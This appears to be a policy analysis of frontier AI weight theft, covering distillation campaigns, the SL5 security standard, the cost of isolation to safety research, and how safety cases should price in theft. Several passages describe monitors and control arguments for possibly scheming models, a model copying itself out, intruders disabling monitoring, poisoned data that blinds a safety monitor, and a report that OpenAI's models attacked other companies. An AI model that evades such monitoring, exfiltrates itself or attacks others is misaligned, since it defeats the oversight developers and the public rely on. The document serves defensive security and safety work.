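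The measured lag may also understate how far China is behind the models that a thief would most want. It is an average over many tests, so China could be further behind on a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. Developers also have unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, and a comparison limited to models that outsiders can test would miss how far ahead these are.

### How much does distillation already give away?

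Distillation already gives rivals some of a model's capability. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
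|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The total is nearly 190 million exchanges. The other two developers, SenseTime and MiniMax, used less direct methods. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to American models, and Anthropic believes it did so to collect the conversations.

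Anthropic made these counts itself and decided which company was behind each campaign. The counts don't show how much the rivals' models improved. Transformer points out that nobody outside Kimi's developer knows how much of the model's ability comes from distillation and how much from the developer's own ideas.

Distillation makes weight theft matter less for misuse. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model. So some dangerous capability is already reaching models that Anthropic can't monitor, even if its weights are secure.

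Distillation works much less well on restricted models, though. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Anthropic's filters spoiled the results. Zhipu gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

Chinese developers have stayed close behind American companies partly by copying models they can access. If American companies don't release their best models publicly, Chinese developers may fall further behind and would gain more by stealing the weights. This weakens both the argument from distillation and the argument that similar models will arrive within months.

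In a race between states, distillation is a poor substitute for theft because the rival still has to train its own model, which takes the chips Liang said he couldn't get. The difference would be greatest for a model that speeds up AI research. Its developer could keep it for internal use, leaving rivals few answers to copy, so they would have to steal the model or build their own.

### Would a state keep a stolen model to itself?

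A government that steals a powerful model has good reasons not to share it. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give the same capability to the government's enemies, including terrorists who might attack it. These reasons are a strong reply to the worry that theft by a state would make a dangerous model available to everyone. But the state could still misuse the model itself, and its hackers are among the people that restricted release is supposed to exclude.

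The reply also depends on who runs the model. An intelligence agency might keep it on a few secure servers. But if the government wanted the model to strengthen the country's AI industry, it would probably have to share it with companies, which have the engineers and many of the chips. Transformer notes that Chinese AI companies tend to publish their weights, at least for now. A company could use the stolen model to train its own and publish that, which would spread much of the dangerous capability even if the stolen file stayed secret.

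If AI speeds up research, a stolen model becomes more valuable, and the government that stole it has more reason to restrict it to a few trusted teams. That should reduce the risk of a leak to terrorists. But the government would then be using the model for research, the use that does the most damage to the other country's lead.

In a race between states, theft harms the developer more if it goes undetected. A developer that knows its weights were stolen can reconsider how long to slow down, and its government can respond. If the developer doesn't know, it may spend months on safety work because it believes it is six months ahead, while a rival uses the same model to overtake it.

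## Can state-proof security be built in time, and what would it cost safety research?

SL5 security will probably come too late for the first models that can automate AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to give developers the option of using it by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. In November 2026, it told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

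Developers could still have SL5 for later models if they start now on the parts that take longest. SL5 would slow research of every kind, and safety researchers have particular reason to worry because much of their work needs close access to the newest model.

### What developers would have to change

Frontier models now run on internet-connected machines, many in cloud companies' data centres. Researchers change their code constantly and rely on software that outsiders maintain. Thiergart and colleagues would change nearly all of this.

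| Area | What the SL5 draft requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Windowless, shielded rooms based on US standards for handling secret intelligence, with interlocking double doors | Developers can't add these at short notice |
| Hardware supply | AI chips with special security features; inspection for counterfeits and tampering | Chip makers need years to develop the features |
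| Network | No connection to any outside network | Training one model across several sites may become impossible |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, with the strictest for people who handle weights | Private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can |
| Software | Only tested and digitally signed code on machines that hold weights | Researchers can't try things out freely |
| Incoming data | Screening for hidden attacks on the model | Nobody can yet detect these reliably |

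Software is hard to secure, even if a developer replaces outside packages with its own. New internal tools have few users, so their flaws may go unnoticed for longer. The developer would also have to hire more engineers, any of whom could insert a flaw on purpose.

### The first draft of an SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 and had about 40 members when Thiergart described it that May. Its technical group alone has since grown to 100. The task force wants developers to be able to have SL5 in place within six months of deciding to, which means doing the slow work before that decision.

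Version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026, covers only requirements that take years to meet. A developer can change its password rules in a week, but it can't add a security feature to a finished chip.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Complete isolation rules out a public product, so a company that still needs revenue from its best model to pay for chips would find SL5 much harder to accept.

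Three requirements would change daily work the most:

1. **A physical limit on outgoing data.** The weights sit in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated group of machines in a single building. Hardware caps how much data can leave, as in RAND's SL4 benchmark. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft doesn't set the cap, which depends on the size of the model.
2. **Two cleared people in the room.** Only staff with the highest clearance may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times. They fill in a background form modelled on the US government's, give interviews, and go through screening again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that close monitoring of staff is feasible under California's privacy laws, or how to screen people who aren't US citizens.
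3. **No live coding next to the weights.** Researchers can't type commands and see what happens inside an enclave. They have to submit code for testing and signing first. Outside the enclave, but still on the isolated network, AI models can run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of the code.

A company that met every requirement in the draft still wouldn't reach SL5. The draft leaves out most ordinary security controls, which the task force plans to add later, and includes no controls designed specifically for misaligned models. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the task force lists the value of that self-certification as an open question.

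### Chips that run a model without revealing it

An AI chip sits in a server whose main processor, called the host, normally has a good deal of control over it. An attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the chip's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. In the version that SL5 calls for, it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which gives the chip an identity that nobody can forge.
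2. The chip uses protected keys to sign a record of the software it is running, so that the owner of the weights can check it from a distance. This is called attestation.
3. The owner sends encrypted weights. The chip blocks the host from its memory before decrypting them.
4. The chip encrypts data again before sending it to other chips or back to the host.

A user can then get answers from the model while the weights stay unreadable to the people who run the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a service of this kind that protects both the customer's data and the model. (Pattern Labs is the former name of Irregular.)

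Current chips do only part of this. SL5 requires the AI chip itself to control memory isolation and code checks, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips these depend on a protected area in the host's processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Commercial designs are also not meant to stop physical attacks.

An attacker could also leak the weights by combining permitted operations that are harmless on their own. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip check the order of tasks. A developer could instead merge operations into larger blocks and verify that no sequence of blocks leaks anything. This wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it could complicate the developer's software.

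In *AI Security Priorities*, an expert panel convened by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. None of the six projects the panel considered most cost-effective was about secure hardware. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to developers, though the paper discloses this and went through independent review.

RAND's proposal for secure inference data centres is more optimistic, because it covers only finished models. It uses one-way data links and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A site that runs one fixed model has much less to protect than one where hundreds of researchers train new ones, so RAND could be right that developers can build these sites now, even though SL5 for research remains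 years away.

### What Anthropic has built so far

Anthropic's roadmap includes "moonshot" security projects, which are experiments with unusually strong protection. In April 2026 it chose two:

| Project | Aim | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mock secure research environment | Find out how its main research tasks would work under extreme security, and how much productivity it would lose | Prototypes running; list of necessary controls complete, with some going into use |
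| Inference verification | Check that answers really come from a particular set of weights | Prototype running on live traffic |

Anthropic first planned to finish the initial phase of the mock environment by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September, because it wanted to spend the resources on more immediate security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

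By October it sounded more hopeful. It said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. But it had not focused on physical security to match, such as guards and shielded rooms, and its update gives no figure for lost productivity. That figure would be the most useful result for other developers, because the argument about SL5 depends on how much it would slow their work.

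Inference verification protects against someone secretly altering or replacing a model, but it doesn't make the weights harder to copy. Anthropic now signs all its internal model traffic, and the system has caught one harmless error.

Anthropic also plans to harden its systems broadly by 1 July 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements on a private list. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building more of its own. The deadline falls after early 2027, which is the earliest Anthropic thinks its AI systems could automate research.

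OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 policies gave outsiders less to check. AI Lab Watch points out that OpenAI had not yet written its security standard for "Critical" models, and that Google DeepMind gave no details of how it would reach the RAND levels it recommended. But OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former Google DeepMind security chief contributed to the SL5 draft. MATS, a research training programme, says the SL5 team is now working with frontier developers on mock data centres, but MATS doesn't name the developers.

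### What isolation would do to safety research

Safety researchers mostly learn about a model by testing it. They try to make it misbehave, retrain it to see what changes, or examine what happens inside it. Few general theories of AI behavior can replace these tests, and results from an older model may not apply to a new one. A rule that keeps most people away from the newest model therefore removes much of what safety researchers need.

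Other researchers would lose time too, since training and improving a model requires its weights. But they can often try an idea on a small model and use the large one only if the idea works. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a particular model deceives its users has to test that model. A developer short of review staff might also approve product experiments before safety experiments.

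The limit on outgoing data is especially hard on interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal calculations. If a thief could compress the model to 200 gigabytes, and the cap made copying it take five years, about 110 megabytes could leave each day. At four bytes per token, that is 27 million tokens of text, enough for a large research group. But if the model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, a full record of its internal state takes 3.2 megabytes per token. The daily allowance would cover only 34 tokens.

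Interpretability work would therefore have to happen inside the enclave, where the SL5 draft places it. The main obstacle there is the ban on live coding. A researcher might need to run 20 short experiments, each based on the result of the last. If every new piece of code takes a day to review, the work takes at least 20 days, even if each experiment runs for only a few minutes.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose saving capacity by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. This could also remove useful evidence, because safety researchers read that reasoning for signs that a model is planning something its developers don't want. A developer that followed this suggestion would need to monitor the reasoning inside the enclave and let researchers see it there.

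Outside evaluators would find access even harder. A visitor from METR or the UK AI Security Institute who lacked the highest clearance would need a cleared employee as an escort at all times. To get that clearance, the evaluator might have to accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on future jobs. The developer would also decide who passes the vetting, so it could keep out a critic. Anthropic has promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on what access they need and how to protect their independence. It would be sensible to settle the clearance rules at the same time.

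Isolation does help safety by making it harder for a model to copy itself out or to attack other companies, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. But researchers would still need to bring in large amounts of data, which an attacker could use for sabotage. For instance, corrupting the examples used to train a monitoring model might make it miss dangerous behaviour. The SL5 draft requires developers to screen incoming data, but Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods wouldn't stop a sophisticated attacker.

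### Designs that would reduce the conflict

Most researchers can work without handling the weights, because what they need is to send a model questions, adjust its training or measure something inside it. A developer could offer these operations through a controlled interface, much as customers already use a model without receiving a copy. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a trial of this idea, covering all internal research and training, among its possible moonshots. It was not one of the two projects chosen in April.

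For interpretability, the interface could include a library of approved measurements. A researcher would choose the layers and prompts, the calculation would run inside the enclave, and only a short result would leave it. This would suit routine work, but a researcher with a new method would still have to wait for a review. AI could speed up those reviews, though a developer would need to be sure the reviewing model was trustworthy.

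Outside evaluators could use the same interface from a secure room elsewhere on the isolated network. They would also need a way to retrain the model, because tests on the public version can miss what a thief could get a stolen copy to do. Inference verification could let evaluators check that the developer has supplied the right model and not a safer substitute. This works only if they can trust the verification system, so someone independent would have to inspect it.

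Researchers can do some of their work on weaker models, which the SL5 draft allows outside the enclaves. A developer could require them to work out a method on those models and use the newest model only for the final test. That would save a lot of reviewing, but it wouldn't reveal behaviour that appears only in the strongest model.

### Who would pay for SL5?

Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argues that no company will adopt SL5 alone, because it would slow development and make the company less competitive. He thinks strong security requires coordination, but secrecy makes that difficult because a company can't easily prove how secure it is, so its rivals will suspect it of cutting corners. He also thinks that preparing in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. He suggests that, for now, developers concentrate on work that AI won't speed up much later, and say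 openly what security they would choose if they had no competitors. He bases his view of the costs on conversations with security specialists, not on measurements.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage accepts much of this. He wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and agreed that a measure that halved a company's speed would be untenable. But he thinks developers can reduce the slowdown by protecting less and sharing the research. He would stop trying to protect most research secrets and concentrate on the weights, which few people need to access.

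Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to support confidential computing and free, well-documented software for giving employees access to a model without letting them copy it. He said confidential computing could not yet handle production-size models and had not been tested enough against serious attackers. He compares weights to the keys that secure internet traffic, which billions of people rely on but very few can reach. The comparison is encouraging, but a key is small enough to stay in one device, while a frontier model has to run on many chips at once.

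Whether SL5 helps a developer keep its lead depends partly on how much it slows the developer down. If a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival that might steal its model, and SL5 slows it by 20 percent, it loses 2.4 months of its lead in a year. If the rival steals the model, the developer loses all six. SL5 therefore helps on balance only if it reduces the chance of theft that year by more than 40 percentage points. If shared research cuts the slowdown to 5 percent, the developer loses 0.6 months, and the threshold falls to 10 points.

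But a company's closest competitor may be another American company that would never try to steal its weights. Slowing down lets that competitor catch up whether or not a foreign state attempts a theft. The country might gain from SL5 even if the company loses, which supports Stein-Perlman's case for coordination. Brundage's shared research would make an agreement easier to accept, but it probably can't replace one unless the remaining slowdown is very small.

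The US government has begun some of the shared work. NIST (2026), the American standards body, included sessions on the SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 standard in a July workshop on data-centre security. It also published draft guidance for AI data centres. The guidance is voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says it could later become part of government contracts. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a much larger national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Public funding would help with these, but the developer's research would still slow down.

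### Why weaker security is still worth having

A developer that can't stop the strongest states can still reduce the number of people able to steal its model. For example, 200 criminal groups might each have a 1 percent chance of stealing it in a year, and five states might each have a 10 percent chance. If their attempts are independent, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one criminal group succeeds, and a 92 percent chance that at least one group or state does. Security that stops all the criminals but none of the states would lower the chance of theft to 41 percent.

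Criminals may sell a stolen model to anyone, while a state would probably keep it secret. Each additional thief is also another possible source of leaks. SL3 would therefore change who is likely to have the model and do a lot to limit misuse by small groups. RAND thinks developers could put SL3 controls in place within six to twelve months. They wouldn't have to wait for new chips or buildings.

The same improvement does little for a plan that depends on staying ahead of a foreign state, because the state's chance of success remains 41 percent. SL4 would help more, by forcing the state to use its best people and tools or risk failure. But if two other developers have equally capable models at SL2, the state might steal one of those instead, so the benefit of one company's better security depends partly on how well its competitors protect their weights.

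## How much is a safety argument worth once theft is plausible?

A safety argument that assumes custody covers only part of the risk, because it leaves out what happens if someone steals the weights. A simple formula adds the missing part:

total risk = (1 − t) × risk while held + t × risk if stolen

Here t is the chance that the weights are stolen while the model is still dangerous. The risk while held is the chance of a catastrophe if the weights stay with the developer, which is usually the figure the safety argument supports. The risk if stolen is the chance of a catastrophe if a thief gets a copy.

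Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.1 percent while the developer holds the weights and 2 percent if they are stolen, and that the probability of theft, t, is 20 percent. The total risk is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.48 percent. This is nearly five times the 0.1 percent in the developer's argument, and theft accounts for five-sixths of the total.

Theft can matter a lot even when it is unlikely. With the same two risks, theft contributes half of the total risk when t is about 4.8 percent. A developer that is 95 percent sure of keeping its weights could still be reporting only about half of the risk.

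The formula also helps a developer decide what to improve next.

| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.48% |
| Better classifiers and monitoring cut the risk while held to a tenth | 0.41% |
| Better security halves the chance of theft | 0.29% |
| Better defences in the outside world halve both risks | 0.24% |

Making the safeguards ten times better helps less here than halving the chance of theft, because the safeguards only affect the smaller part of the risk. The last row covers measures such as repairing the software that runs power grids, which reduce the damage from an attack or its chance of success, whoever holds the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) leaves such measures out of its argument but explains how its calculation could include them.

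### How much theft can an argument tolerate?

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate t. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried a new method on other hard-to-measure doubts. They had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model act as an expert panel and judge eight possible flaws in a cyber safety case. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62 and 73 percent, although the flaws ranged from biased testers to attacks that nobody reports. The narrow range of estimates across such varied flaws suggests that the method isn't yet precise enough to estimate t.

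A developer can instead work out how high t could go before its claim fails. If it promises to keep the total below 0.2 percent, t in the example can be at most (0.2 − 0.1) ÷ (2 − 0.1), or about 5.3 percent. It then has to argue that theft is less likely than that, which is easier than arguing for an exact figure.

Strict safety targets allow only a tiny chance of theft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative target of at most a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. If a stolen copy carried a 2 percent chance of such an event, the chance of theft would have to stay below 1 in 200,000 a year, even if the safeguards on the developer's own copy were perfect. RAND's scale offers nothing close to that assurance, since even SL5, its highest level, is meant to stop most, not all, top-priority operations by leading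 states. A developer with such a target would have to show that the model would do little harm even if stolen.

### When several developers hold equivalent models

Someone who wants a dangerous capability needs to steal only one of the models that have it. If three developers hold equivalent models and each faces an independent 10 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. If one of them makes its weights completely secure, the chance falls only to 19 percent.

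It is reasonable for a developer to count only the marginal risk from its own model if others will soon have the same capability. Suppose the model in the first example would stay dangerous for two years, with risk building up evenly, but an equally capable open model will appear after six months. The developer's model then adds risk only in the first six months. Both risks fall to a quarter of their earlier values, and the chance of theft in that period is about 5.4 percent. The total risk is about 0.05 percent, roughly a tenth of the original but still twice the 0.025 percent given by an argument that assumes no theft over the same period.

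Counting marginal risk works less well when the other models are also at risk of theft. Suppose each of the three developers independently had a 50 percent chance of losing its weights. The chance of at least one theft would be 87.5 percent. But each developer could truthfully say that its own weak security added only 12.5 points, since the other two would probably lose a model anyway. Those three figures add up to only 37.5 points, so the three safety arguments together would leave out most of the risk.

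Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly guards against this. It requires the company to state in its Risk Reports the absolute risk that remains, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if Anthropic adds little to the risk others cause. It also defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risk from a rival's poor security may not count as unavoidable, because the rival could improve its security or a government could require it to.

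### When safeguards fail together

The formula assumes that the safeguards work normally for as long as the developer holds the weights. But an intruder who takes over an administrator's account might be able to copy the weights and switch off the monitoring that should reveal the theft.

Suppose again that the chance of theft is 20 percent, and that monitoring misses one theft in ten. The chance of an unnoticed theft is then 2 percent. If most thieves get in through an account that also controls the logs, monitoring might miss eight in ten, and the chance of an unnoticed theft rises to 16 percent. After such a theft, the developer would carry on as if its safety argument still held, and would never start any plan that depends on discovering the theft. An intruder who disabled the monitoring without copying the weights would also increase the risk from the model while the developer still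 holds it.

A common cause of failure weakens an argument that relies on backup layers, because the second layer has to work when the first doesn't. The conclusion of a safety case, though, often needs all of its claims to be true. Barrett and colleagues calculate that a fragment of a case with seven independent parts needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each part to reach 95 percent overall. If the developer adds a claim that the weights will stay in its custody, and has 80 percent confidence in it, the overall figure drops to 76 percent. If the doubts share a cause, they tend to come true together, so the figure could be a little higher, but it can't exceed the 80 percent for custody alone.

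A more cautious method is to add the doubts. The total is 5 + 20 = 25 percent, which leaves at least 75 percent confidence. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of this method too, but the lower bound is valid whether or not the failures are independent.

These percentages measure confidence in the argument, not the chance of disaster. If the weights are stolen, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the thief may still do no harm. A developer can therefore choose between a strong claim that it can't be very sure of ("nobody will steal the weights") and a weaker one that it can defend better ("the total risk, including theft, is below 0.5 percent").

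### The identity of the thief

A single figure for the risk if stolen hides large differences between thieves. The 2 percent in the first example could be the average of two groups:

| Thief | Chance of theft | Risk if this thief succeeds | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals, who sell or leak the model | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| A state, which keeps it secret | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |

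Suppose the developer installs security that stops all the criminals but doesn't hinder the state. The chance of theft falls only from 20 to 15 percent, but the total risk falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.235 percent. Someone who looked only at the chance of theft would badly undervalue the improvement.

The figures also depend on the harm being considered. Theft by criminals matters most for misuse by novices, while theft by states matters most for losing a lead over a rival country. A developer that makes safety arguments about both harms for one model needs to do a separate calculation for each.

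### Is security another team's job?

A developer could reply that its argument is only conditional. The statement "if the weights stay here, the risk is low" can be true even if theft is likely, and keeping the weights in place is the security team's job.

Engineers routinely make conditional arguments. A train brake designer may assume, without surveying the railway, that no track is steeper than a certain limit. This works because the people who build the track know the limit, have to keep to it, and have accepted responsibility for that part of the argument.

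Safety engineers can record such arrangements in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a method of drawing safety cases as diagrams. Adelard's *Modular GSN extension* describes symbols for cases split into several parts, or modules. An "away goal" points to a claim in another module, and another symbol marks a goal that is covered by a contract between modules. An "away assumption" only repeats an assumption from another module. A misuse argument should treat custody of the weights as an away goal, linked to a security argument that supports it. If the misuse team assumes that the weights are secure, and the security team assumes that no state wants them badly enough to use its best tools, neither document contains an argument that the weights are safe from a determined state.

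*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) proposes that the safety and security teams work separately but share information at set points to produce one case together. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) adds that they need to agree on how a risk in one field affects the other. For a frontier model, the safety team would have to tell the security team which thieves would invalidate its argument if they got the weights, and the security team would have to say which of those it can't stop.

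Combining safety and security arguments has been hard even in older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields despite efforts to combine them. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about the Chinese word for both safety and security, cites British government guidance that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security. By that standard, an argument that assumes the weights cannot be stolen is not a complete safety case, though it can still be a useful part of one.

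### What an unanswered doubt does to the case

In safety engineering, a reason to doubt part of a safety case is called a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares looking for defeaters in an argument to looking for hazards in a machine. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, and theft can produce all of them:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a copy of the weights for sale online.
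- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as an audit that skipped one of the cloud companies.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. The classifiers may work as well as the tests suggest, but it doesn't follow that the model is safe, because a thief can run it without them.

To remove the undercutting defeater, the developer has to add a claim about custody of the weights and support it, because more testing of the classifiers can't remove it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the same process for driverless vehicles and similar machines, where dealing with a wrong assumption can mean adding new claims and evidence to the safety case.

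Barrett and colleagues' method marks a claim with an unresolved defeater as "unsupported", along with every claim above it, including the main one. The model may still be safe, but the developer hasn't yet shown that it is, even if nobody has found any sign of a theft.

A developer may have a good reason to dismiss a defeater, but the reason can become outdated. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down both the reason and the assumption behind it, so that reviewers know when to look again. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic left more insiders out of its ASL-3 standard partly because relatively few employees could steal a model. If it recorded that assumption, the company would know to reconsider whenever it opened a data centre or added another cloud partner, since either could give more people access to the weights.

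### Where the conditional defence breaks down

The defence fails if the security team promises less than the argument requires. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) is unusually clear about what control arguments require. In these arguments, the developer prevents harm by restricting and monitoring a model that might have bad intentions. The paper lists protection from theft as an assumption, because a thief could run the model without those controls. It says that security must match the interest of likely attackers, including insiders and leading states. A developer that relies on a control argument but is protected only against criminals and corporate spies hasn't met this condition.

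For automated research, Anthropic recommends protection against top-tier states but doesn't promise to provide it. It lists its plan and its recommendation in neighbouring columns of the same table, so readers can at least see the gap.

The defence also fails if nobody compares the two documents. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for developers includes checking the assumptions in AI safety cases against those in cases about infrastructure. Outside reviewers could do this too, but Anthropic's rules don't guarantee it. Anthropic may divide the sections of a Risk Report among reviewers by expertise. A biologist could then approve the misuse argument and a security specialist could approve the list of controls, without either noticing that the argument depends on stopping attackers the controls can't stop. Anthropic could easily fix this by asking one reviewer to read both parts and report whether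 they match.

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the central claim begins "If safeguards are kept in place", but little evidence supports the separate claim that they will be. That evidence consists of the developer's own procedures and one statement that no outside actor "seems likely to be motivated and capable" of removing the safeguards. Much more evidence supports the claims about testing the safeguards, including details of how the developer pays its red team.

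That sentence is easier to accept for the attackers in the example, novices with less than $30,000, because few of them could break into a frontier developer. But they could use a copy that someone else had stolen, and the sentence doesn't mention employees.

A theft would also defeat the example's emergency plan, which gives the developer a month from when the safeguards start to fail to repair them or restrict access. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the agreed limit three months after someone found a jailbreak that worked on every question, so a one-month response was fast enough. If thieves published the weights instead, the risk could rise in much the same way, but restricting access to the developer's service wouldn't stop it.

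### A claim that takes theft into account

The claim in the example reads "Safeguards will be kept in place for the duration of the deployment, or improved." A developer could replace it with something like this, in which all the details are invented:

> Until 30 June 2027, criminal groups and insiders acting alone, including cloud providers' staff, are unlikely to obtain a usable copy of the weights. The claim does not cover states or groups of insiders. Section 5 estimates the added risk if one of them steals the model, and the total in Section 1 includes it. In December 2026, an outside auditor inspected all four sites that hold the weights. A hired team then spent eight weeks trying to copy the weights, starting from an ordinary engineer's account, and failed. The claim expires early if another site receives the weights, if more than 40 people have access, or if a later test succeeds.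 If there is an unexplained transfer of more than 20 gigabytes, or a credible report that someone has a copy, the developer will treat it as a suspected theft, withdraw this claim within 24 hours, and warn the government and other developers. It will assume that an unguarded copy exists until it has good evidence otherwise, and it will not train a stronger model on the affected systems until it knows what happened.

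The new claim is longer and weaker, but a reader can check it. Excluding states, the most capable thieves, is acceptable only because another section deals with them.

The evidence can support calling theft "unlikely", but not much more. One team's failure over eight weeks doesn't show that the chance of theft is below 1 percent, especially since a real gang could take longer and break the law. A developer that needed a figure that low would have to run more tests and explain how they compare with real attacks.

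The expiry date matters because companies often change before their safety documents are updated. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case should state how long it is valid and which changes would require a new one. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. Its description of the company's security could be seven months old by the time the next report replaces it. If a new data centre opened in the second month, readers might rely on an outdated claim for five months. An early-expiry rule avoids this, as long as the developer announces when the claim has lapsed.

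The plan for a suspected theft can reduce the harm, though it can't get the copy back. Software companies could hurry to fix flaws that the model can find, and firms that make DNA to order could screen their customers more carefully. The developer would also stop relying on a lead that it may no longer have. These steps cost money and cause embarrassment, so it is better to agree beforehand on what counts as a suspected theft than to argue about it when one may have happened.

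### Alignment results that don't depend on custody

Theft doesn't reduce the value of general knowledge about alignment. If researchers find a better way to detect deception, or a training method that makes models more honest, other developers can still use it after a model is stolen, even if the thief ignores it. Negative results also stay useful. Evidence that a popular test misses hidden goals, for example, is still a good reason not to rely on that test.

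Theft alone doesn't weaken the evidence for claims about the developer's own copy of the model. If careful tests showed that the model wasn't sabotaging the company's research before the theft, the developer can still rely on those results afterwards, unless the intruder also altered the model or the test records. The developer should check for such changes.

The same tests are weaker evidence about a copy that a thief has retrained. An inability result can still hold for that copy if the testers retrained the model as thoroughly as a thief would. In the formula, the risk if stolen is then close to the risk while held, so the chance of theft, t, hardly affects the total. If both risks are 0.1 percent, the total is 0.1 percent whether t is 5 percent or 50 percent.
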